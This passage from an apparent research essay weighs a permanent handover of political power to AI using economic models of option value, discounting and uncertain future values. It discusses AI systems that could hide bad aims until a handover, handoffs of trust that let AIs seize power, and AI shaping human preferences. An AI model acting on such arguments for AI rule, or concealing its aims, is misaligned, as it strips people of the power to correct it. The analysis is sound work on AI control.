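That comparison proves less than it seems to, because an AI ruler could leave people free to choose their own work and partners and take over only the decisions that a whole society makes. A single voter almost never changes those decisions, so someone who values collective control for its own sake must value belonging to a society that governs itself. A supporter of a handover can agree that this has value and still think a cure for cancer is worth more.

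Neumayer concluded that whether wealth can replace nature is a matter of belief. Hormio disagrees, arguing that justice between generations gives us a reason to keep options open even if we don't know what later people will prefer. On this view, we owe them a range of choices rather than a set amount of welfare. The argument seems to fit control even better than nature, because a society that has lost a forest can still decide what to do next. Hormio accepts that closing an option can be right if doing so removes a great threat, as eradicating malaria would, and supporters of a handover to AI think it would remove several such threats. But unlike eradicating malaria, which takes away only an option that hardly anyone wants, a handover would take away the power to decide about everything else.

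### What people say they would accept

In surveys about the environment, 14% to 24% of respondents put protecting it first whatever it costs. Neumayer gives these answers little weight because the respondents didn't have to make the sacrifice. The same doubt applies to surveys about political control, but some researchers have at least made people choose between control and money.

In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person compared seven pairs of imaginary societies, which varied at random in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health insurance, what it takes to get ahead, and whether people chose the government in free elections. Dividing the effect of elections on a society's rating by the effect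 of income gives the raise that would make up for losing elections. That raise was 168% of average national income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. But the incomes offered ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond the choices people faced.

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, repeated the experiment in eight countries, added safety from crime, and offered incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the average. The median American needed a raise of 119%, little more than half the earlier figure, though other changes in the method may explain part of the drop. The median raise was 170% in Argentina, 90% in Mexico, 80% in South Africa, 67% in the Philippines, 46% in urban India, 41% in Singapore and 27% in urban China. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable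 Outcomes?* found that people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States consistently prioritized living in a safe country with free elections.

The 2026 experiment also provides evidence about σ. Free elections increased a society's appeal by about the same amount whether the income on offer was above or below average. Because extra money mattered less at higher incomes, the raise needed to make up for a lack of free elections was much larger there, roughly 50% to 100% of average income compared with 20% to 50% at lower incomes. We would expect this if losing control reduces welfare by the same amount at any income, which supports discounting the loss at δ rather than r. However, the evidence only covers incomes up to about three times the average, and an AI boom could raise incomes far beyond that.

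Elections are also an imperfect proxy for human control. Respondents probably imagined human rulers, who might censor or imprison them, so part of the price reflects fear of bad government rather than attachment to control itself. A benevolent AI might need to offer less. But countries that lose the right to vote have often regained it, and the price could be higher for a permanent handover, which can't be reversed. Williams writes that a handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

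Suppose, even so, that control is worth as much to everyone as elections are to the median American in the 2026 experiment. With η at 1.25, welfare is −4c^(−0.25), as before. A 119% raise lifts it from −4 to −3.29, so v is 0.71. A hundredfold boom adds 2.74, almost four times as much. If a handover were the only way to get that boom, the boom would easily make up for the lost control.

If people first became a hundred times richer by delegating tasks to AI while keeping control, they would want far more wealth in exchange for giving it up. Making up for a v of 0.71 would take about 2,700 times today's consumption, or 27 times what they already had. If they already had more than roughly 1,000 times today's consumption, no further wealth would be enough, because welfare from consumption has a ceiling. With η at 1, a 119% increase in their own income would make up for the loss at any level of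 wealth.

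## Uncertainty about what descendants will value

All these prices come from people alive today. A permanent handover would also bind people born in 2200 and later, who may care far more about governing themselves than the median American does now, or may consider the idea outdated. Environmental economists face the same problem when they ask how much oil or forest to leave to people whose preferences nobody knows.

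Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth, thought that we owe people in 2200 a general capacity to live as well as we do, rather than any particular list of things, because we don't know what they will like or what technology they will have. In his lecture *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, published by Resources for the Future, he defined sustainability as preserving productive capacity indefinitely. This is a form of weak sustainability, but Solow made an exception for a few unique things, such as Yosemite, that people want to keep for their own sake.

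Supporters of a handover can appeal to this argument, because descendants who are a hundred times richer would have far more productive capacity. But since we don't know what those descendants will want, the capacity helps them only if they can direct it towards whatever that turns out to be. An AI ruler could leave their personal choices alone, but they would lose the ability to decide things as a society.

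### When uncertainty is a reason to conserve

Solow's argument leaves open how much of any one thing to keep. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, worked this out for a fixed stock of something like oil, which people can use only once. At some unknown date, tastes change for good. With probability π, people then value the resource more, and using it brings them 1 + α times as much welfare as it would bring us. Otherwise it brings them only 1 − β times as much. The average of the two is

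Γ = π(1 + α) + (1 − π)(1 − β).

If Γ is 1, the possible increase and decrease balance, and the best plan is the same as if we knew tastes would never change. Uncertainty by itself is no reason to save more oil, and we should save more only if we expect descendants to value it more on average.

In a simplified version with two generations, no discounting and η at 1, the best share to leave our descendants is Γ/(1 + Γ). If they are equally likely to care 50% more or 50% less than we do, Γ is 1 and we should leave them half. If the chance that they will care more rises to 75%, Γ is 1.25 and we should leave them 56%.

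Uncertainty about how much descendants will value oil doesn't give a cautious society a reason to save extra. Descendants who care more about oil would use whatever we left them in the same way as descendants who care less, because caring more multiplies every benefit by the same number, and that doesn't change the best way to use up a stock.

Tastes affect what people do with a forest. In a second version of the model, people get welfare both from consuming the resource and from having it around, and only the value of having it around is uncertain. If we keep a forest, descendants who don't care about it can still cut it down, but they can't bring back one we have cut, even if they love forests. Beltratti and colleagues show that the stock worth keeping until tastes change may be larger or smaller than under certainty, depending on how likely people are to care more. They suspect that being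 able to consume the stock later makes it more attractive to conserve now, but they could not prove it.

Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, found that these results depend on an assumption about how consumption and nature interact. In their model, the environment renews itself at a steady rate while consumption wears it down. If the benefit of extra consumption doesn't depend on the state of the environment, society should again conserve more only when it expects descendants to care more about nature on average. If society doesn't know when tastes will change, it should act on a weighted average of its own concern for nature and the concern it expects later. The weight on later concern is s/(δ + s), where s is the yearly chance that tastes change. With s at 2%, this weight is 95% at Stern's δ of 0.1% and 57% at Nordhaus's 1.5%.

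The answer changes if a worse environment makes extra consumption more valuable, as air conditioning is worth more in a hotter city. A society with a poor environment and weak growth prospects may then do best to conserve more while it waits to learn what later people will want, whereas one with a good environment and strong growth prospects may do best to consume heavily now, as insurance against later deprivation. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert think this could explain why many rich countries have responded to global warming as they have. But their calculation compares the welfare of people with different tastes, and in this version the comparison depends on the unit used to measure environmental quality. Measuring the same forest in hectares instead of square miles can change the advice, so I would not base a policy on this result.

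If all descendants would want to keep control, uncertainty about how strongly they will value it works like the oil case, so we can use the average value of v, the amount that control adds to a year of life, and ignore the spread around it. The spread matters if some descendants would want to keep control and others would want to give it up, because they would then do different things with the power to choose.

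### What a free choice is worth

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later, as we choose a restaurant before we choose a meal. Someone who likes flexibility considers a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and may prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that such a person behaves as if unsure of their own future tastes. A set A is worth

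V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where s is a possible taste, p(s) is its probability, u(x, s) is how good option x is for someone with that taste, and the maximum is over all the options in A. The value of the set is therefore the average, over possible tastes, of the best option in it.

Suppose humanity can either spread through space or stay on Earth and restore it, and descendants are equally likely to prefer either course. They get 10 units of value from the course they prefer and 4 from the other. If we fix one course now, they get 7 on average. If they can choose for themselves, they get 10 whichever they prefer, so leaving them the choice adds 3. If we were 90% sure what they would prefer, fixing that course would be worth 9.4 on average, and leaving them the choice would add only 0.6.

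Kreps later reinterpreted the model as an account of unforeseen events, which makes it better suited to the far future. Nobody in 1726 could have listed the questions that divide voters today, but a person can value keeping options open without knowing which questions will arise.

It is hard to tell from people's behaviour why they want to keep options open. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) points out that standard theories of preference for flexibility cannot separate tastes from beliefs. Someone who would give up 3 units of value to keep two options open may see a 50% chance of losing 6 units by being stuck with the wrong one, or a 25% chance of losing 12. If a survey found that people would pay a great deal to preserve their descendants' choices, we still wouldn't know whether they expected values to change much. Sadowski proposes separating tastes from beliefs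 by observing how people's choices between sets of options vary with outside circumstances.

### If an AI could choose better than descendants

Kreps's formula assumes that people free to choose will pick what suits them best, but societies often fail to do this. Voters may want cheaper housing for decades and not get it, and countries get into wars that few of their citizens wanted. Suppose descendants who keep control end up on the course they prefer with chance q. Their freedom is then worth 4 + 6q instead of 10. If q is one half, their freedom is worth no more than a course we picked for them at random.

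Suppose an AI in charge would put descendants on the course they prefer with probability a. The expected value is then 4 + 6a, so descendants do better with the AI choosing whenever a exceeds q. If q is 0.6 and a is 0.9, they can expect 7.6 by choosing for themselves and 9.4 if the AI chooses.

I think this is the strongest case for a handover, because it judges the outcome by descendants' own values and doesn't require the AI to know better than they do what they should value. The case is stronger if Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues are right that people will gradually lose influence over economies and governments, because q would then fall while people still formally had control.

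If people also value choosing for themselves at k points, the AI is better only if a is greater than q + k/6. With q at 0.6 and k at 1, a must exceed 0.77. The comparison should also let self-governing descendants use the same AI as an adviser. If they followed its advice four times out of five and otherwise did as well as before, their chance of getting what they want would rise from 0.6 to 0.84. They would then get 9.0, compared with 9.4 under AI rule, so even a mild liking for self-government would make it the better option. A supporter of AI rule therefore has to show that people would ignore good advice often enough, or follow it slowly enough, to lose most of its benefit.

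The argument also depends on the value of a, which nobody has measured. Developers can test how well an AI serves people who are alive now and able to complain, but the argument concerns how well it would serve people in 2200, who would live in circumstances no tester has seen and could no longer correct it. A partial test would be to train an AI only on writing from before 1850 and ask it what people in 1950 would value. A high score would show that the AI could predict later values, but we would still need evidence that an AI in power would act on them.

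Whether the AI keeps updating may matter more than how accurate it is at the start. Suppose that at the handover it has a 95% chance of choosing whichever of two courses people prefer, and that it never updates, while each new generation has a 20% chance of coming to prefer the other course. The chance that the AI's choice matches people's preference falls to 77% after one generation, 66% after two and just under 60% after three. By then, descendants with only a 60% chance of choosing correctly by themselves would be slightly better off without the AI, but they could not take back control if the handover was irreversible.

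It is also unclear which values the AI should update to. It could follow what people say they want, but then it would copy their mistakes. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI instead pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Such an AI could overrule every living person on the grounds that they would agree after enough reflection. It might be right, but people would have no independent way to check, and an AI that had misjudged them would give the same justification.

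### Values that the handover itself would shape

An AI can make its choices match people's values by learning what they want, or by getting them to want what it has already chosen. Either way, *a* would be close to 1. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to fit what is available adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway.

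Children who grew up under AI rule might see no point in elections, much as few people now miss the right to settle a quarrel by duelling. The AI could cause this without manipulating anyone on purpose, since it would probably run the schools and supply much of the entertainment. *Varieties of Doom* discusses an extreme case from fiction, in which everyone a person meets is the same AI, CelestAI, in disguise. People in that situation might sincerely report that they were content, but their reports would be very weak evidence that CelestAI had served their values.

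We could judge a handover by the values people would have had without it, but those values would also be shaped by the institutions people grew up under. People who grow up in democracies, for example, learn to value voting partly because it is what they have. If people prefer whichever system they were raised under, whether AI rule or self-government, we can't determine which is better by asking each group whether it is satisfied.

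Elster looks instead at how a preference came about. He distinguishes people who reconsider what they want after thinking about the alternatives from people who come to want less, without noticing, because the alternatives have gone. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would keep the preference if the other option came back. Some former subjects of dictatorships can answer that question because they have since voted. Nobody could answer it after a permanent handover to AI, so later approval of AI rule would be weak evidence that the handover was right.

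### Moral progress and moral drift

The discussion so far has counted giving descendants what they value as success, which ignores the possibility that their values are wrong. An AI that faithfully served Roman citizens in the year 100 would have protected slavery, and if its goals had never changed, it would still be protecting slavery now.

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that we are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society did things that horrify us but that most of its members accepted, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. A society can also be wrong in many ways, including about who counts morally, what it owes them and which problems are most urgent. If we were 95% sure of our answer to each of ten independent moral questions, there would still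 be a 40% chance that at least one answer was wrong. Williams concludes that we should put more effort into moral inquiry and keep our institutions flexible enough to act on the results.

William MacAskill draws a similar lesson in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that humanity should explore moral questions for much longer before settling on one set of values. But he also argues that the abolition of slavery depended on a campaign that could have failed. If so, human control allows moral progress but doesn't guarantee it.

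The economist Robin Hanson is less confident that values improve. He argues that our distant descendants would probably hold values we find alien even if nobody built AI, so much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. He also warns that modern cultures change their values quickly, with little to weed out harmful changes, and gives falling birth rates as an example. If this is right, people who refuse to hand control to AI because they want to protect present values may lose those values anyway.

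We can compare these views by supposing that one of the two courses is right, worth 10, and the other is wrong, worth 4, whatever people at the time prefer. The present generation has probability c of picking the right one, and later people have probability w. Fixing the course now then has an expected value of 4 + 6c, and leaving it to later people has an expected value of 4 + 6w. If c is 0.7, fixing it is worth 8.2. Leaving it open is worth 9.1 if moral progress raises w to 0.85, but only 7 if later values are so unpredictable that w is 0.5. In the second case, uncertainty about what later people will value is a reason not to leave the choice to them.

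In Kreps's model, an extra option can never do harm, because we judge each later choice by the tastes of the person who makes it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the model so that people can sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their later options. A dieter, for example, may choose a restaurant that serves no cake. A generation that expects its descendants to be tempted by something terrible could likewise want to remove that option.

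We can't easily tell whether w is higher or lower than c. Past moral change would look like progress to anyone who holds the values it ended in, even if values had drifted at random, so how the change happened is better evidence than how it looks to us now. Opponents of slavery publicized the testimony of enslaved people and answered the arguments of slaveholders, which is some reason to think people learned something. We have no such reason when values shift because of advertising or because some groups have more children than others.

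Supporters can't claim that the same AI would both adapt to descendants' changing values and prevent those values from drifting, unless it can tell progress from drift. Such an AI might abolish a great wrong centuries before people would have noticed it. But at first, most people would find its decision as bizarre as those of an AI whose aims had gone badly wrong, and they would need a way to tell the two kinds of AI apart before they gave up the power to object.

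### Could AI systems be our descendants?

All of this assumes that the descendants whose values matter are human. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should eventually let artificial beings replace us entirely. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds like ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, and that we can fairly easily leave out human flaws such as ageing and cruelty. He argues that we should give later generations much better lives whenever this requires relatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who exists.

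That principle draws on a familiar problem about future people. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a century from now almost everyone alive will owe their existence to the policy we choose. Most of us still think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even though this would make no particular person worse off. Shiller argues that if we have reason to avoid a worse future, we have a similar reason to bring about a better one. On this view, artificial beings could use limited land, energy and materials to live better lives than ours, so humanity should make way for them, without force or suicide, by having fewer children or none.

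Shiller answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make life meaningful, we could give artificial beings the right amount of both, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had that amount. Medicine might perfect people instead, but Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing a body that evolved for survival. If the world would be poorer without humans, a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the diversity they add. Shiller accepts that critics can read the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious.

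That doubt doesn't defeat the argument by itself. If artificial lives would be three times as good as ours and there were a 40% chance that they involved any experience, replacement would have an expected value of 1.2, compared with 1 for carrying on. But there would also be a 60% chance of ending all human experience and leaving no experience in its place. Someone who won't risk everything on one uncertain judgement can accept Shiller's principle and still want a large human population to continue alongside the artificial one. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* defends creating artificial beings on the different ground that they could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that lives like ours continue after we die. This supports adding to our descendants, but not replacing the human ones.

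Shiller asks who will live, but a handover determines who will make the decisions. An AI could rule the world without feeling anything, or be conscious and have only one vote as a citizen. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* is closer to the question of control. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and asks which unaligned AIs would still be good successors, meaning that we should be glad for them to be in charge. He gives an example that he admits is implausible. We could simulate an Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would not be trying to do what we want, but they might be decent, and we would hope for the same treatment in their position.

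Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do, as parents are for their children. Christiano replies that we could just as well compare AI to the companies we create, and that few people would be moved by an automated soft-drinks company spreading across the galaxy in pursuit of profit. He thought the question of which AIs would make good successors might be the most important one in moral philosophy at the time.

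Critics think that Christiano's readers are often too pessimistic. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes much of the belief that an unaligned AI would create almost nothing of value to the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. AI systems are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their aims might be closer to ours than those of a civilization that evolved elsewhere, yet people tend to assume that an AI's preferences will be alien or random without an extraordinary effort. I find this training only partly reassuring, because an AI could understand what people value without sharing those values, as a swindler can. And if we approve of an AI civilization because it makes art or cares for its members, we are still judging it by present human values, which may be mistaken.

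If AI systems were our descendants, it would not in itself be a loss for them to hold power. Every generation gives way to the next, and parents don't usually regard this as a defeat. But each new generation can change its mind, and a permanent handover to a single AI with fixed aims would take this ability away from all later AI systems as well as all later humans.

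## The value of keeping the decision open

Refusing a handover now leaves people free to accept one later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out in 1974 how to value that freedom, and the French economist Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year. They were studying projects that permanently destroy a natural area.

### A dam and a valley

Suppose a dam would be worth 20 in the coming period and 40 in the period after that, but would flood a valley forever. The valley is worth nothing in the coming period. Later it will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal odds, and by then people will know which. Its value might depend, for example, on whether a plant that grows there cures a disease.

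| Choice today | If the valley is worth 100 | If the valley is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Never build | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, then choose | 100 | 40 | 70 |

An analyst who uses the valley's average worth of 50 will recommend the dam, which is worth 60. But people who wait can expect 70, because they will build only if the valley turns out to be worthless. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that in all-or-nothing choices like this one, replacing uncertain benefits with their averages makes irreversible projects look too good, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

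If people waited but learned nothing, their best choice would be to keep the valley, which is worth 50 on average. Being able to learn therefore adds 20. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, because economists already used "option value" for the premium that cautious people pay to be sure of having something later.

Michael Hanemann clarified in 1989 that the option value of 20 is the value of the information to someone who has not built yet. The advantage of waiting over building is only 10, because without any learning, waiting would be 10 worse than building. If the dam were worth 35 in the coming period instead of 20, the option value would still be 20, but building now would give 75 and beat waiting. So showing that a handover would destroy option value is not enough to show that people should refuse it.

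In a handover to AI, the early 20 stands for cures and wealth that arrive sooner, and the valley stands for self-government. Kreps's formula measures the value of keeping a choice open when later tastes are unknown. In a handover, a fact may also be unknown, such as whether the AI's aims are what its developers believe they are.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Now let value in the second period count for only a fraction β of value today. Building is then worth 20 + 40β and waiting 70β, so building wins if

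20 + 40β > 70β, or β < 2/3.

β falls below two-thirds at a discount rate of about 4% a year if it takes ten years to learn what the valley is worth, and at 1.4% if it takes thirty. Someone who discounts at Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% would therefore build at once rather than wait thirty years, while someone who uses Stern's 0.1% would wait up to four centuries.

Impatience matters less when most of the value comes later, as it would if a handover's effects lasted for centuries. If everything in the second period were ten times as large, building now would be the better choice only if β were below 1/15, which over thirty years requires a discount rate above 9.4%. That threshold is well above any δ in the climate dispute, but below the 21% that the Ramsey rule gives for money during a hundredfold AI boom. An economist who applied the 21% rate to self-government would therefore conclude that people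 should give up self-government immediately.

For waiting to be worthwhile, people must also be likely to learn something from it. If the chance of learning the valley's worth in time is p, waiting gives 50 + 20p, which beats building only if p is more than one half. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. That time helps only if people use it. If thirty years passed and nobody studied how AI systems come to have their aims, people in 2056 would be guessing much as they do now.

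The case for waiting also assumes that the dam is permanent. If people could remove it and restore the valley for free, building now would be worth 90, because they would get the early 20 and could still choose the better use of the land later. If the chance that they can do this is only ρ, building is worth 60 + 30ρ, which is better than waiting when ρ is more than a third. So a handover can be worth trying even if people might not be able to reverse it.

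### Two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy

Option value gives countries a reason to cut emissions early, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. It also gives them a reason to wait, because cutting emissions means building wind farms and power lines and closing coal plants, and they can't recover the money they spend on this if warming turns out to be mild.

Charles Kolstad found in the 1990s that sunk investment in cutting emissions mattered more in his model than the permanence of emissions, so the prospect of learning about the climate was a reason to cut somewhat less at first. Permanence matters only if people later want to remove carbon from the air, since otherwise they can emit less from then on. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of better information can justify either higher or lower emissions today. Arrow and Fisher's result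 is clear-cut because building a dam is an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a country can choose any level of emissions.

In Robert Pindyck's 2000 model, greater uncertainty usually favoured delay. Adopting a climate policy committed society to the cost of long-term emission cuts, while waiting another year added only one year's emissions. The case for early action is stronger if a little extra warming could trigger a sudden change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

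Pindyck's reasoning mostly favours waiting before a handover, because waiting another year gives up one year of benefits, while accepting commits people for every year afterwards. Kolstad's reasoning is more favourable to supporters of a handover, because being unable to take power back matters only to the extent that people are likely to regret giving it up.

### Adopting a technology that may turn out to be harmful

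*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, a disaster reveals this at some unknown date. Some sectors that have switched can then go back, but others cannot and continue to suffer the damage. A more capable technology does more damage, because people misuse the same abilities that make it productive.

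Let O be a sector's output with the old technology, growing at g_O, and N its output with the new one, growing at g_N. People currently think the technology is harmful with probability m. If it is, a disaster has a yearly chance a of happening, each sector using the technology has a chance k of being stuck with it, and the yearly damage is D times N. With a discount rate of r, a sector should switch once

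N − O > m × a × k × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(r − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching this year. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so m falls. Sectors therefore switch one after another, starting with those where the technology could do the least damage.

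Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with m starting at 20% and a disaster that would take twenty years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, and the damage would be between one and five times their output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at 2%, and both technologies start out equally productive. The table shows when sectors should switch under the condition.

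| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half have switched | year 35 | year 48 |
| All have switched | year 43 | year 59 |

A technology that grows faster should start spreading earlier but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors. Faster growth makes a disaster worse for anyone who can't stop using the technology, and it makes later output so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces the total. The result reverses if the possible damage is smaller than the technology's own output, because even a harmful technology is then worth using eventually. If people aren't sure how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large justifies a longer delay.

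Nobody could leave a full handover, so it is closer to a sector with k at 1. Setting k to 1 in the condition for the most dangerous sector raises the wait from 43 to 53 years with the slower technology, and from 59 to about 71 years with the faster one.

Companies will usually switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, companies in the most dangerous sectors count damage of 5 as about 2.2. With the faster technology, they would all have switched by about year 41 instead of year 59. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, governments can let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and ban it in the most dangerous ones until a set date. For AI, this would mean delegating low-stakes work early and the powers of government last, if at all.

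The model can't represent the growth that supporters of a handover expect. It assumes an extra pound is worth the same however rich people are, so total value becomes infinite if the technology grows as fast as the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4%, it can't handle growth of 16.6% a year.

It also assumes that a harmful technology will eventually reveal itself even if few people use it. That is plausible for something like disinformation, but an AI with bad aims might behave well for as long as people could dismiss it. In the example, m falls from 20% to about 3% after forty years without a disaster. If half of the original 20% came from dangers that would appear only after a handover, m would fall only to about 12%. People would then have to learn about the AI's aims some other way, such as by examining its internal workings. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may be able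 to learn about a technology only by using it. In that case, trying it in a few sectors first may be better than waiting.

### What people can lose by waiting

About 60 million people die each year, and a cure that comes later can't help them. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the gain from longer lives is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. Unlike extra consumption, longer lives don't lose value as people get richer, so they can justify taking larger risks.

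The only deaths that count against postponing a handover are those that an AI would prevent if it were in charge but not if it were under human control. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 5% of all deaths, or 3 million a year. Waiting ten years would then lead to 30 million deaths. With a little over 8 billion people alive, a 0.4% risk of killing everyone amounts to about the same number of expected deaths. If waiting lowered the risk of a mistake that kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, it would prevent more expected deaths among people alive today than it caused.

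People could also destroy themselves while they wait. In the dam example, suppose that waiting leaves a chance c of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that wipes out all later value, and that acting now would prevent it. Waiting is then worth 70 × (1 − c), which is less than 60 once c is more than one in seven. Over thirty years, that is a risk of only about 0.5% a year. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues describe would also lower the value of waiting, because people who have already lost control can no longer choose whether to hand it over. Anyone who cites these dangers in support of an early handover also has to show that it would reduce them rather than add a worse one.

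*AI 2040* (2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo works with, recommends that the United States and China keep the choice open by agreeing to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why he would not wait much longer. Arms-control agreements tend to fall apart, and the last of the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its AI chips might need little more than a decade to build a superintelligence in secret. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough. Alexander also expects the danger from AI to fall as researchers learn more, while dangers such as war and pandemics build up. Eventually, further delay would do more harm than good, and he thinks that point is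 decades away, not centuries.

A rival might also hand control to AI first. *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns that in a race with China, the American government could hand control to AI systems earlier, even if those systems might have bad aims, because this might make it easier to gain a decisive advantage. China could reason the same way. Suppose each side values the outcome at 70 if both wait, at 60 if it hands over now, whatever the other does, and at 20 if it waits while the other hands over in a hurry. Waiting is then better only if the chance of the other side going first is less than 20%. Two governments that would both prefer to wait could each hand over because they fear the other will.

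### If later people choose badly

Keeping a choice open helps only if the people who inherit it use it well. Waiting is worth 70 only if they always build when the valley is worthless and never when it is valuable. If they make the right choice with probability q, waiting is worth 20 + 50q. This beats building now only if q is above 80%, and it beats a permanent ban on the dam, which is worth 50, only if q is above 60%.

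Later people could easily fall short of that. A dictator might control the decision, or voters might ignore what researchers had learned, as governments often ignored climate scientists. AI companies could also use the waiting period to make themselves harder to refuse. If we expected q to be 70%, waiting would be worth 55, and someone who trusted today's calculation would build.

But the people deciding now are fallible too, and they know less about AI than people will in thirty years. Supporters of an immediate handover can use this objection only if they have some reason to think that today's politicians or executives will judge better than their successors. One possible reason is that in a few years competition could be fiercer and AI systems more persuasive, whereas today's governments still have time to deliberate. An opponent of handovers could use the same prediction to argue for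 a lasting ban.

Wrongly refusing a handover loses a few decades of its benefits, while wrongly accepting a permanent one does harm for as long as AI rule lasts. Leaving the choice open gives every generation a chance to make the second, worse mistake. If each has a 5% chance of accepting a bad handover, the chance that at least one of ten generations will do so is 40%. Requiring two generations in a row to agree would cut it to about 2%, if their mistakes were independent and everybody obeyed the rule.

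### The long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a much longer wait, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. This period could last for centuries or far longer, but people could go on living ordinary lives and making smaller decisions during it.

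Someone with a δ of zero would lose very little from the delay itself. Ord estimates that the part of the universe that people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so it would shrink by two-millionths during 10,000 years of thought. At a δ of 1.5%, anything that happened after those 10,000 years would carry almost no weight, so there would be no point in waiting.

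Safety is the harder requirement. If the combined yearly risk of extinction and of losing control, h + λ, stayed at 0.2%, people would have about a 14% chance of remaining in control for 1,000 years and almost no chance of doing so for 10,000. To have an even chance over 10,000 years, they would have to cut the risk to about 0.007% a year. Ord therefore argues that humanity should make itself safe before it begins the long reflection.

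Robin Hanson objects that only a very powerful world government could stop everybody from acting irreversibly for so long. Such a government would face no competitors and might never allow the reflection to end, or might allow only conclusions it liked, so the attempt to avoid lock-in could cause it. A shorter period with several independent governments would carry less of that danger, but one of them could more easily break the agreement.

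Some people would have AI systems protect the reflection. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs in charge should at first pursue only minimal aims, such as ending the immediate danger of human extinction, preventing coups and protecting people's deliberations from manipulation. They would avoid large changes and keep their own abilities close to human level. Decisions about settling space would wait until the AIs understood human values better. This handover is more cautious than Alexander's God scenario, but people would still rely on the AIs to give power back.

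### Handing over in stages

Whether people can take power back depends on whether they have handed off decisions or trust, a distinction Kokotajlo makes in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People hand off decisions when AI systems in practice make the choices, even if a human still signs off on them. They hand off trust when the AI systems could take over if they tried. Kokotajlo compares handing off decisions to a child king approving whatever his vizier suggests. The king can still dismiss the vizier as long as the army obeys the king. Once the army answers to the vizier, the king can get his power back only if the vizier agrees.

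People can hand decisions to AI and still be able to take them back, but they can take back a large handover of trust only if the AI lets them. Kokotajlo expects most governments and companies to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. For a time, AI systems might be able to seize power while officials still slowed them down on problems that the AIs could solve better. People would then risk losing control irreversibly without getting most of the benefits.

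In *AI 2040*, most of the stages come before any handover. The United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. They register their AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI systems become more capable at a pace they set together, and mid-decade they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. These systems work under close guard on making more capable AI safe. According to Alexander, they could put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem, which would teach people far more than the same period without such help.

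Around 2040, once people are very sure of the AIs' aims, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected politicians and other human leaders keep making policy, but an AI controls the nuclear weapons and can stop a coup. In practice this combines a night watchman with a Kemalist AI, so it is probably the stage that people could not undo. The earlier stages would give people better evidence, but people would still have to make an irreversible decision.

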